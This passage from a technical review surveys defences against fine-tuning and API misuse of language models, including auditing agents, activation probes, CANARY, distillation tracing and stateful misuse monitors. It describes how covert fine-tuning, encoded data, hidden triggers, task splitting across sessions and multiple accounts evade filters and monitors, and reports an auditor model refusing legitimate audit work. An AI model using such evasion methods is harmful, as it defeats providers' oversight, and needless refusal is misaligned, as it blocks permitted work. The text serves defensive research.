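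Coin flips illustrate the limit. Suppose there are two sets of recorded flips, all of them fair. The flips in set A are independent, while those in set B come in pairs in which the second flip always matches the first. An inspector sees one flip at a time and has to decide whether to flag it as coming from set B.

Let a be the probability that the inspector flags a head, and b the probability that the inspector flags a tail. Heads and tails are equally likely in both sets, so the inspector flags the same share of each:

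flag rate for set A = flag rate for set B = (a + b) / 2

The detection rate always equals the false positive rate. To catch 90% of the flips in set B, the inspector must wrongly flag 90% of those in set A. A more skilled inspector would do no better, because a single flip contains no information about which set it came from.

An inspector who looks at pairs can easily tell the two sets apart by flagging any set in which ten pairs all match. This rule would catch set B every time and wrongly flag set A about once in a thousand times, because the probability of ten matches in set A is (1/2)^10.

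A screen that judges each fine-tuning example separately can miss what the model learns from the relationship among examples, because training adjusts one set of weights using all of them. Later tests and filters have the same weakness if they judge each reply or conversation alone, so adding more of them may help less than it seems. If three checks each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but an attack that exploits a weakness they share can get past all three every time.

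The coin example is idealized, since harmful data will rarely match harmless data perfectly when each example is judged alone. But small differences help a pointwise detector only a little. If harmful flips came up heads 52% of the time, an inspector judging single flips could do no better than flag every head, which would catch 52% of the harmful flips and wrongly flag 50% of the harmless ones. Counting the heads in 10,000 flips would reveal the bias, but that requires checking the set as a whole instead of one flip at a time.

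Pointwise screening is still useful against less careful attackers. A data check should reject examples as openly harmful as the ten used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Davies and colleagues also built a stronger monitoring system, which missed their own attack but caught other fine-tuning attacks.

The demonstrations also covered narrow tasks. Davies and colleagues obtained answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through OpenAI's service, and choosing the right option is much easier than writing a working procedure. The 99% figure for GPT-4 measures compliance, not how correct or useful the answers were, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

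The argument also does not rule out checks that consider many items together. A provider could analyse a whole dataset, link the jobs and conversations of one account, examine the trained model's internal activity or have an AI agent audit the job. Davies and colleagues recommend more research on such multi-point defences. Some would require providers to keep more records. Microsoft says its safety evaluation stores only whether it judged each model deployable. Those verdicts would be enough to count an account's failed attempts but not to compare the data behind them.

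Checking several examples together can also miss a pattern. Suppose coin flips come in groups of three, each with an even number of heads. Every flip is still fair and every pair still looks independent, so only a test of all three reveals the pattern. A dataset of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Even a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false alarms if a provider ran it on every pair, so the provider needs some idea of which relationships to look for.

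## Checking the whole fine-tuning job

A provider has the customer's training examples, the model they produced, and a copy of the model from before training. Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 draw on these resources. One is an AI agent that reads the examples and questions both models. Another is a probe, which analyzes the trained model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The third, CANARY, measures how far training has shifted that activity.

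### An AI agent as auditor

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools over many steps) inspect fine-tuning jobs. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with written instructions and no special training. The agent receives the customer's dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, and must reach a verdict before the customer can use the new model.

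The agent has up to six tools. It can read training examples one at a time, or ask a smaller model to read the whole dataset in batches and report anything suspicious. It can ask both models the same question and compare their replies. It can run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, or adapt that benchmark to what it has found in the data. It can also write and run short programs, for example to decode text.

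The adapted benchmark can expose a model that behaves well until someone prompts it in the way the attacker intended. An agent that has read the training data can work out how the attacker might prompt the model and try the same approach. If the fine-tuned model then answers harmful requests that the original refuses, the agent has direct evidence that the fine-tuning caused the change.

The agent finishes by writing a report and assigning a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any model whose score reaches it as a suspected attack.

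To test the agent, Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks, including hidden triggers, encoded content and a few harmful examples buried in a large harmless dataset. The other five were harmless, though some were deliberately difficult cases, such as a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset with buried harmful examples, it flagged about 11% of the harmless items and none of the harmful ones.

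The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models per set. The table shows the percentage of attack audits the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
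| Data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Data, questions, dataset summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same four, plus running code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught 56.2% of attacks with its fullest set of tools and 19.4% with the standard benchmark alone. It caught every kind of attack at least some of the time, including encoded ones that had got past earlier defences. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained no readable sign of harm.

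An audit using only the data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with about $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the test. The other tools make audits longer and more expensive.

Detection also depends on which model is the auditor. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless models low scores, as it should, but could not draw out harmful behaviour from the harmful ones. Anthropic's larger Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text or material about weapons of mass destruction. A provider may therefore need an auditor with fewer restrictions than the models it sells.

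### Why more tools did not always help

Adding the dataset summary to the adapted benchmark lowered the agent's detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but raised it slightly, from 57.6% to 59.5%, at a 5% false positive rate. The agent could evidently still recognise attacks, but it had also started giving very high scores to a few harmless models.

A few such scores have a large effect because a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. Suppose the agent gives 90 of the 160 attack audits a score of 9 or more, but only five of them a 10. If one harmless audit gets a 9, the provider can set the threshold at 9 and catch 56% of attacks. If three do, the provider has to raise the threshold to 10 and catches only 3%.

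Some of the high scores for harmless models were partly justified. An agent with more tools is more likely to notice when harmless training has weakened a model's refusals. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. Other scores were wrong, as when the agent rated a harmless protein dataset high-risk because it mistook the contents for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong auditor can itself cause a harmless model to misbehave. Trying the same prompt on the original model should reveal when this has happened, if the agent runs that check.

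An agent can also use a good tool badly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an agent look for them with different tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered an additional tool, the agent never used it. It also misread good evidence, for example by mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy. Its task was somewhat different from that of Egler and colleagues' agent, since it knew there was something to find and didn't have the training data, but their agent could fail in the same ways.

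Repeating the audit worked better than adding tools. In a second experiment, Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a model and gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. Using only the data and questions, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. It costs at least ten times as much, but that is little compared with the price of the average fine-tuning job.

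### What the 1% false positive rate rests on

The 1% figure corresponds to one false alarm in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not independent, because they were 20 repeats on each of five models.

Five models can't represent the variety of jobs that customers submit. Even if none of the five reliably causes false alarms, up to 45% of customers' models could still do so, by the same statistical standard. Egler and colleagues also measured the false positive rate on the same audits they used to set the threshold, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. But they chose harmless models that were hard to judge, so ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms. A provider could find out by running the agent on a few thousand of its own past jobs.

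The detection rate is uncertain too. An attacker who knows about the agent could prepare data to confuse or distract it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Reading the trained model's internal activity

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), by Jack Youstra and colleagues, describes a detector for one kind of covert fine-tuning, in which the customer trains a model to understand encoded harmful requests. An encoded request can look harmless to a filter, but the trained model has to understand the request to answer it, and signs of that understanding may appear in the model's internal activity. The limit on screening texts one at a time therefore doesn't fully apply, because this activity depends on what the model learned from the whole dataset.

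The detector is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It takes the model's activity at one layer when the model reaches the last token of a prompt x. This activity is a list of numbers, h(x). In its standard form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

p(x) = σ( w · h(x) + b )

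Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the same function as in Qi and colleagues' constrained objective, which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h(x) were just (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability about 82%. A provider can set two thresholds, rejecting anything above the higher one and sending anything between them for review. The calculation adds very little to the computation needed to run the model.

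Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on activity from many fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmless and some malicious, so that it wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of one copy. They tested it on their Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). Its harmless models cover general conversation, protein science and distillation from stronger models, and each of its seven attacks uses a different encoding. Four of the encodings were used in training the probe, two others resembled those four, and the last belonged to a new family.

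The table shows the percentage of encoded harmful prompts that each method caught. Where a column covers several encodings, it gives the lowest and highest results.

| Method | Encodings seen in training | New but similar encodings | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0 | 0–0.2 | 0 |
| A separate Claude model told to look for codes | 45.8–100 | 80.7–100 | 100 |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4–99.9 | 88.5–99.7 | 99.7 |
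| Probe | 100 | 96.8–99.3 | 99.5 |

The separate Claude model did worst when the encoded text read like ordinary writing, which a human inspector would also be most likely to miss. The probe did well throughout, although its 96.8% on one new encoding falls short of the "over 99%" in the paper's summary. On harmless fine-tuned models, it judged at least 99.6% of prompts correctly. If all of the remaining 0.4% were false alarms, a customer sending 1,000 prompts a day would cause four a day. A provider would therefore do better to watch each account's rate of flags than to act on a single flag.

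All of CIFR's encoded test prompts are harmful, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise encoding instead of harm. Training on plain text alone gave poor results on new encodings, and adding a single family of encodings improved them greatly, but that would happen whether the probe had learned to recognise encoding or harm. If it recognises encoding, it could wrongly flag honest customers who use unusual notation. A test on harmless encoded prompts would settle the question.

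The researchers also did not test the probe against adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and design their attack to avoid it. The probe reads the activity of a model that the attacker trained, so the attacker may be able to train the model to hide the signal. This could be difficult, because the signal is present in more than one place. When Youstra and colleagues removed the pattern their probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe worked almost as well, and this remained true for about 100 rounds of removal and retraining. A provider could therefore run several different probes, although an attacker might still evade them all.

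The probe also hasn't been tested against attacks like those Davies and colleagues used, which hide information in variations of harmless wording. The results come from a single 70-billion-parameter model. Encoded attacks worked poorly on much smaller models and better as size increased, so providers of larger models have more reason to want such a detector, but they would need to retest it at that scale.

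### Comparing hidden states before and after training

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that gives the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and measures how differently the two process them. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need labelled examples of harmful prompts, and neither model has to write a reply.

Raw differences in activity are hard to interpret, because even harmless training changes a model's style and formatting. CANARY filters them with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of punctuation. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active at once. The network has two parts:

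z = top_k( W_enc · h + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activity h into a list of feature strengths z and keeps only the k strongest. The decoder then uses those features to produce ĥ, which approximates the original activity, and training brings ĥ as close to h as possible. In Parekh's tests, the rebuilt activity captured 74% to 88% of the variation in the original.

CANARY calculates its score for each prompt x in two steps:

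Δh(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

S(x) = ‖ Dec( mask( Enc( Δh(x) ) ) ) ‖²

For each prompt, the check subtracts the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, encodes the difference as features, sets the style features to zero and decodes the rest. The score is the squared length of the result. Suppose training changed one style feature by 3 and two non-style features by 0.6 and 0.8, and the features don't overlap. The score would be 9 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 10 with the style feature included, and 1 without it. The provider averages the score over all the prompts and compares it with the average for a harmlessly fine-tuned reference model.

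Parekh fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the advice was harmful, while a comparison method that looked for harm in the models' text detected nothing when the harmful share was below 7.5%. CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5 for harmless persona changes and random text, so it was not reacting to just any change in the model.

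The other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary claims an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination across four kinds of model, but SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the four, scored only about 0.82 at 5% contamination. Its scores varied so much after harmless training that harmful training was hard to distinguish from it.

CANARY also did worse with low-rank fine-tuning, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86. If clean and contaminated scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about a fifth of contaminated models at a 1% false positive rate. Parekh considers low-rank training a self-defeating way to evade detection because it also limits how much harm an attacker can build in. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in harmfulness between low-rank and full fine-tuning, though perhaps not at a rank as low as in the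 CANARY tests. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) reports that fine-tuning services typically use low-rank methods, so providers would usually be running CANARY under the conditions where it does worse.

One of Parekh's calculations also raises doubts. It estimates the smallest share of harmful data, r*, that CANARY can detect at a chosen AUROC:

r* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC) · σ√2 / c

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ is now the spread of clean scores, and c is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. With the published values for the Qwen model (σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25), the formula requires about 5.5% harmful data for an AUROC of 0.95, but Parekh reports perfect detection at 1%. The formula also implies that detection should get easier as the share of harmful data grows, but in the experiments the gap between clean and contaminated scores rose only from 3.28 standard deviations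 at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%. CANARY's score may therefore depend partly on something other than the amount of harmful data, and these results need independent replication.

A provider would also need a clean reference for each kind of job, and it may not have one for an unusual dataset. Setting the threshold is also difficult. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested a simpler detector based on the size of the change in activity, with a threshold meant to flag 2% of ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts without the hidden trigger, its false positive rate was quite different from 2%. Parekh gives a false positive rate below 2.5%, but this reflects where the threshold was set, not a count across many customers' models. All four models had between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, and the harmful data were all medical advice.

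Other methods compare the two models' weights instead of their activity. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers had never compared the two approaches directly, so it isn't clear which a provider should prefer.

### Most flags would be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are malicious. With Egler and colleagues' figures, the agent would behave as follows:

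correct flags = 0.562 × 10 ≈ 6

false alarms = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

share of flags that are correct ≈ 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

The agent would also miss about four of the ten attacks. If the provider used only the standard benchmark and accepted as many false alarms as the agent raises, it would catch about two of the ten, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumption of 10 malicious jobs. With 100, about 36% of flags would be correct, and with only one, fewer than 1% would be. The share depends just as heavily on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. If the true rate were 5.4%, the upper end of the range given earlier, the provider would have about 540 false alarms, and only 1% of its flags would be correct.

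With 10 malicious jobs, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one in 1,800 harmless jobs, for half of the flags to be correct. To be reasonably sure of such a low rate, a provider would have to audit about 5,300 harmless jobs without a false alarm.

### What a provider could do with a flag

If only 5% of flags are correct, automatically banning every flagged customer would punish about 18 honest customers for each attacker. But the agent would have narrowed 10,000 jobs to about 106, which one person could review in less than three weeks at an hour each. The agent's report speeds up the review because it points to suspicious examples and includes the replies the agent obtained, so the reviewer can often repeat the agent's test.

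A second automatic check could shorten the list further. If it confirmed 80% of the real attacks and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 4.5 attacks and 10 false alarms would remain, so 31% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Another agent that reads the same data might make the same mistake about the protein dataset, while a probe would provide a different kind of evidence.

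The provider can also use staged access, which opens up a model gradually instead of releasing or blocking it outright. A customer with a low-scoring model could use it immediately. A customer with a middling score could start with a small number of queries, stricter filters and closer monitoring, and get full access after a period without problems. The provider would hold the highest-scoring models until someone had reviewed them. An honest customer would then face some delay but still get the model. Some would also benefit, because the provider could offer to restore any refusals that their training had weakened.

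How strict a provider should be depends on the base model. When there are 18 false alarms for every correct flag, blocking all flagged models is justified only if stopping one attacker prevents more than 18 times the harm done by blocking one honest customer. That is almost certainly true for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, but unlikely for a small model whose abilities are freely available elsewhere.

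Flags should count against the account as well as the job, because repeated attempts help an attacker here as they do with refusal tests. If the results are independent, three attempts give an attacker an 82% chance of getting past the agent at least once. Restricting the account after the first flag removes much of that advantage, although the attacker may be able to open another account.

### Changing the training instead

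The provider can make every fine-tuning job safer by mixing its own safety examples into the customer's data or by limiting how far training can change the model. Neither method requires the provider to detect attacks or decide who is malicious, so false alarms are not a problem.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as subtly wrong medical advice. The most effective mixing method chose harmless examples that a well-behaved model predicts much better than badly behaved models do. Adding 5% of this material to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% on average across four datasets.

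The method did not stop the model from learning the harmful medical advice itself. After training on it, the model gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, with or without the added examples. Kaczér and colleagues wanted to preserve this narrow learning because they were looking for a method that wouldn't interfere with customers' tasks. But it also means an attacker could still teach the model a specific harmful skill.

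Limiting updates has the opposite problem, because it can block harmless learning. One method penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions. It resembles Qi and colleagues' constrained objective but applies equally to every token. The penalty reduced both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour, but it also kept the model from learning a harmless exercise in which the arithmetic symbols had new meanings. The model scored 0% or 1% on the altered versions of the exercise, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary training. The penalty did not reduce performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so it may be a problem only for customers with very unusual data. *Learning to Stay Safe* adjusts the limit during training, and kept attack success rates between 1% and 9% when 1% to 9% of the training data was harmful.

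Covert attacks can also get past safety data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 in 2024 defeated multiple defences, including added safety data. Safety examples in ordinary language probably do little to change how a model responds to requests in a code that only the attacker uses.

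## Evasion through ordinary API access

A provider that offers no fine-tuning can still lose control of what customers do with its model. The model stays as the developer released it, with its refusals and filters in place, and customers only send it requests. Some train another model on the replies, some divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and some hide who they are so that a ban does little to stop them.

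### Training another model on the replies

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. When an outsider distils a provider's model, the new model can gain some of the original's skill, but the provider's filters, monitoring and account rules don't apply to it. The outsider also decides whether to train it to refuse any requests.

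Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, measured how much hazardous chemistry skill an open-weight model could gain from replies that a protected model's safeguards had allowed. They expressed the gain as a share of the gap between two models:

share of gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the open-weight model's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of a stronger model without restrictions. If W were 20 and S were 70, recovering 40% of the gap would mean an F of 40. The researchers measured a recovery of about 40% with Llama 3.3 70B as the open-weight model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger one. That figure is approximate because a language model graded the answers, and in a separate check it penalised only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

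A filter on replies can't prevent this without blocking replies that are individually acceptable. The provider has to notice who is collecting replies and how many.

### What developers report, and how they traced it

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's replies without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

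Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a threat report in which Anthropic accuses at least seven companies. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

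All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. Its February post gives totals and descriptions but no account records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the traffic. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The NSA, CISA and FBI later made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming six companies and saying they also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. This supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI developers. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a rival's model improved.

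Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

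Individual prompts often looked ordinary. Anthropic searched for many repetitive requests, sent from many accounts, about a narrow range of valuable skills. A calculation from figures in Infobae shows that some accounts stand out much more than others.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
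| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | about 280 |
| Moonshot | nearly 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |

The averages assume that every account was active throughout. A daily cap on each account might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but Moonshot's average of six requests a day per account is normal use. The Moonshot traffic was also hard to recognise by content because, according to Anthropic, the company was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude. Only a check across accounts could have found it.

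Anthropic has responded with classifiers for distillation traffic, tools that look for coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on some new customers. It also shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. Its post gives no detection rate or false positive rate for any of these measures, and we can't infer how many campaigns were missed from the number caught.

Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's replies less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult, because a clear and correct explanation is useful both to customers and to anyone training a model on it. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies already test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one. Withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning protects some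 of the most valuable training material, but Anthropic says Moonshot got around its protections for that reasoning too.

### Safe answers can add up to an unsafe total

Distillation takes many replies, but someone with a single harmful project may need only a few and can ask for them separately. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may not have split up his questions to avoid detection, but a filter that checked each one alone would have had little basis for blocking them.

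Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that it isn't enough to check whether each reply is permissible. What matters is how much closer the replies together bring someone to a forbidden answer. Their measure compares the probability that an adversary gives to the correct answer before the exchange (p₀) and after it (p₁):

leakage = p₁ · log( p₁ / p₀ )

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown, and multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to gains that leave the adversary nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the adversary still doesn't know the answer.

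Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with a filter on both the requests and the replies. Average leakage was 0.95 for divided questions and 0.43 for a method that tried to force a direct answer. The filter raised 0.34 flags per divided attack and 1.15 per direct attack. The rate for divided attacks fell to 0.03 when a different model wrote the questions.

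A provider could in theory guarantee a limit on total leakage. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that randomly withholds replies, and withholds them more often when the worst-case leak is larger. They also prove that any such guarantee makes the model less useful, since honest users need many of the same facts as attackers. The more questions a customer may ask, the more usefulness the model loses. If leakage adds up across replies and the provider tolerates a total of 1, each reply may leak 0.05 when a customer can ask 20 questions, but only 0.005 when the customer can ask 200. Opening a new account would reset the customer's total to zero.

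Stateful monitors, which store earlier requests and assess new ones in that context, are therefore more useful to providers. They avoid the central weakness of pointwise screening, but only if they store the right information.

### Remembering an account's most suspicious requests

For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and well-protected models tended to refuse. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly. When a weak model split the questions into parts, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it answered 50.6% correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but the weak model working alone did no better than chance. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller.

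The researchers first tried to detect the divided requests one at a time. Llama Guard, an open-weight filter from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.60, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. After training on examples of the same attack, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreak prompts.

They then gave the monitor a memory of each user. The simplest version reads a user's most recent requests, up to about 100, and works while many of them are harmful. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues therefore replaced the recent history with a buffer, which works as follows:

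1. A filter scores every request for harmfulness as it arrives.
2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history.
3. A language model reads those 30 together and decides whether they form a pattern of misuse.
4. If it decides that they do, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

If a user sends 400 requests, eight of them harmful and evenly spread, the last 50 will contain about one of the eight. As long as each harmful request ranks among the 30 most suspicious, the buffer will contain all eight.

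The benefit depended on which model read the buffer. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The buffer adds modest overhead, because the provider stores a few requests per user and makes one extra model call for each new request.

An AUROC of 0.86 is still too low for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of the same width, the monitor would catch about 60% of attackers at a 10% false positive rate, and only about 21% at 1%. Adding harmless requests still raised the false positive rate significantly for every classifier the researchers tried. One reason may be that the buffer selects requests by scoring each one individually. A step that looks entirely innocent never enters the buffer, so the pattern-detection model never receives it.

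### Rereading the conversation as it grows

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed another design in 2025, called sequential monitoring. Whenever a new message arrives, a small language model rereads the conversation and estimates whether the requests so far serve a harmful goal. Earlier requests remain part of the assessment, at least until the conversation ends.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests Chen and colleagues' prompts alongside several alternatives. The test set includes 583 harmless conversations and 582 in which a user splits a harmful task across three to thirteen requests to an AI agent. Each monitor gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10.

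The researchers also checked whether the first flag was well timed, meaning that it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. The table shows results with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged (%) | First flag well timed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 |
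| Whole conversation, for overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations that another step picks out | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 0.945 | 94.4 | 13.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9 | 26.1 |

Giving the monitor memory raised the share of harmful conversations it flagged from 78% to about 95%. The monitor did fairly well even without memory, which suggests that many of these tasks contain at least one step that looks harmful by itself. A more careful attacker might avoid such steps, and the main tests did not include anyone trying to evade the monitor. A single model also wrote the agent's side of every conversation, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

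Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because the agent had not yet done anything harmful, but a provider trying to prevent misuse loses nothing by stopping a real attacker early. However, the monitor may be reacting to thin evidence, which would lead it to interrupt honest work too. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. Setting the thresholds beforehand lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

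Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as false positives. That makes sense if a flag blocks the conversation, because the refusal has already prevented the harm. But a refused request is useful evidence if the provider is deciding whether to watch an account more closely.

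The 10% false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. As with audits of fine-tuning jobs, most flags would be false because attacks are rare. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, even with the best monitor in the table. A provider could use such a monitor to select conversations for a more expensive model to check, but not to decide which customers to ban.

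Rereading the whole conversation at each new message also takes more computation. Over 70 messages, a monitor that does this reads 2,485 messages in total, about 35 times as many as a monitor that reads each message once, although it can reuse some of the earlier computation. Pramod and colleagues also averaged five scores from each model they ran themselves, which multiplies the work again.

### Counting what an account has obtained

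If a monitor follows only one conversation at a time, a user can evade it by starting another. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), nine models gave attackers most of what they needed in 18.7% of runs when the attacker put the whole task in a single prompt, 26% when the attacker spread it over one conversation, and 37.4% when the attacker gave each part its own session. The increase varied by model, and two showed no meaningful rise.

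Magnet, their detector, ignores what users say they want and records what the model has given them. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the replies and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The account's inventory V combines the marks from all its sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Once any session produces a component, it stays in the inventory. If session one gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and session two gives (0, 0, 1, 0), the inventory is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two components of four. The provider flags the account when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. That fraction doesn't fall when the account also runs harmless sessions, or rise when it repeats a request.

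Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two detectors, one that judged each session alone and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages, much like Brown and colleagues' buffer. They tested 336 cases and report percentages, which match the following counts exactly if half of the cases were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
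|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 44.6 | 1.8 |
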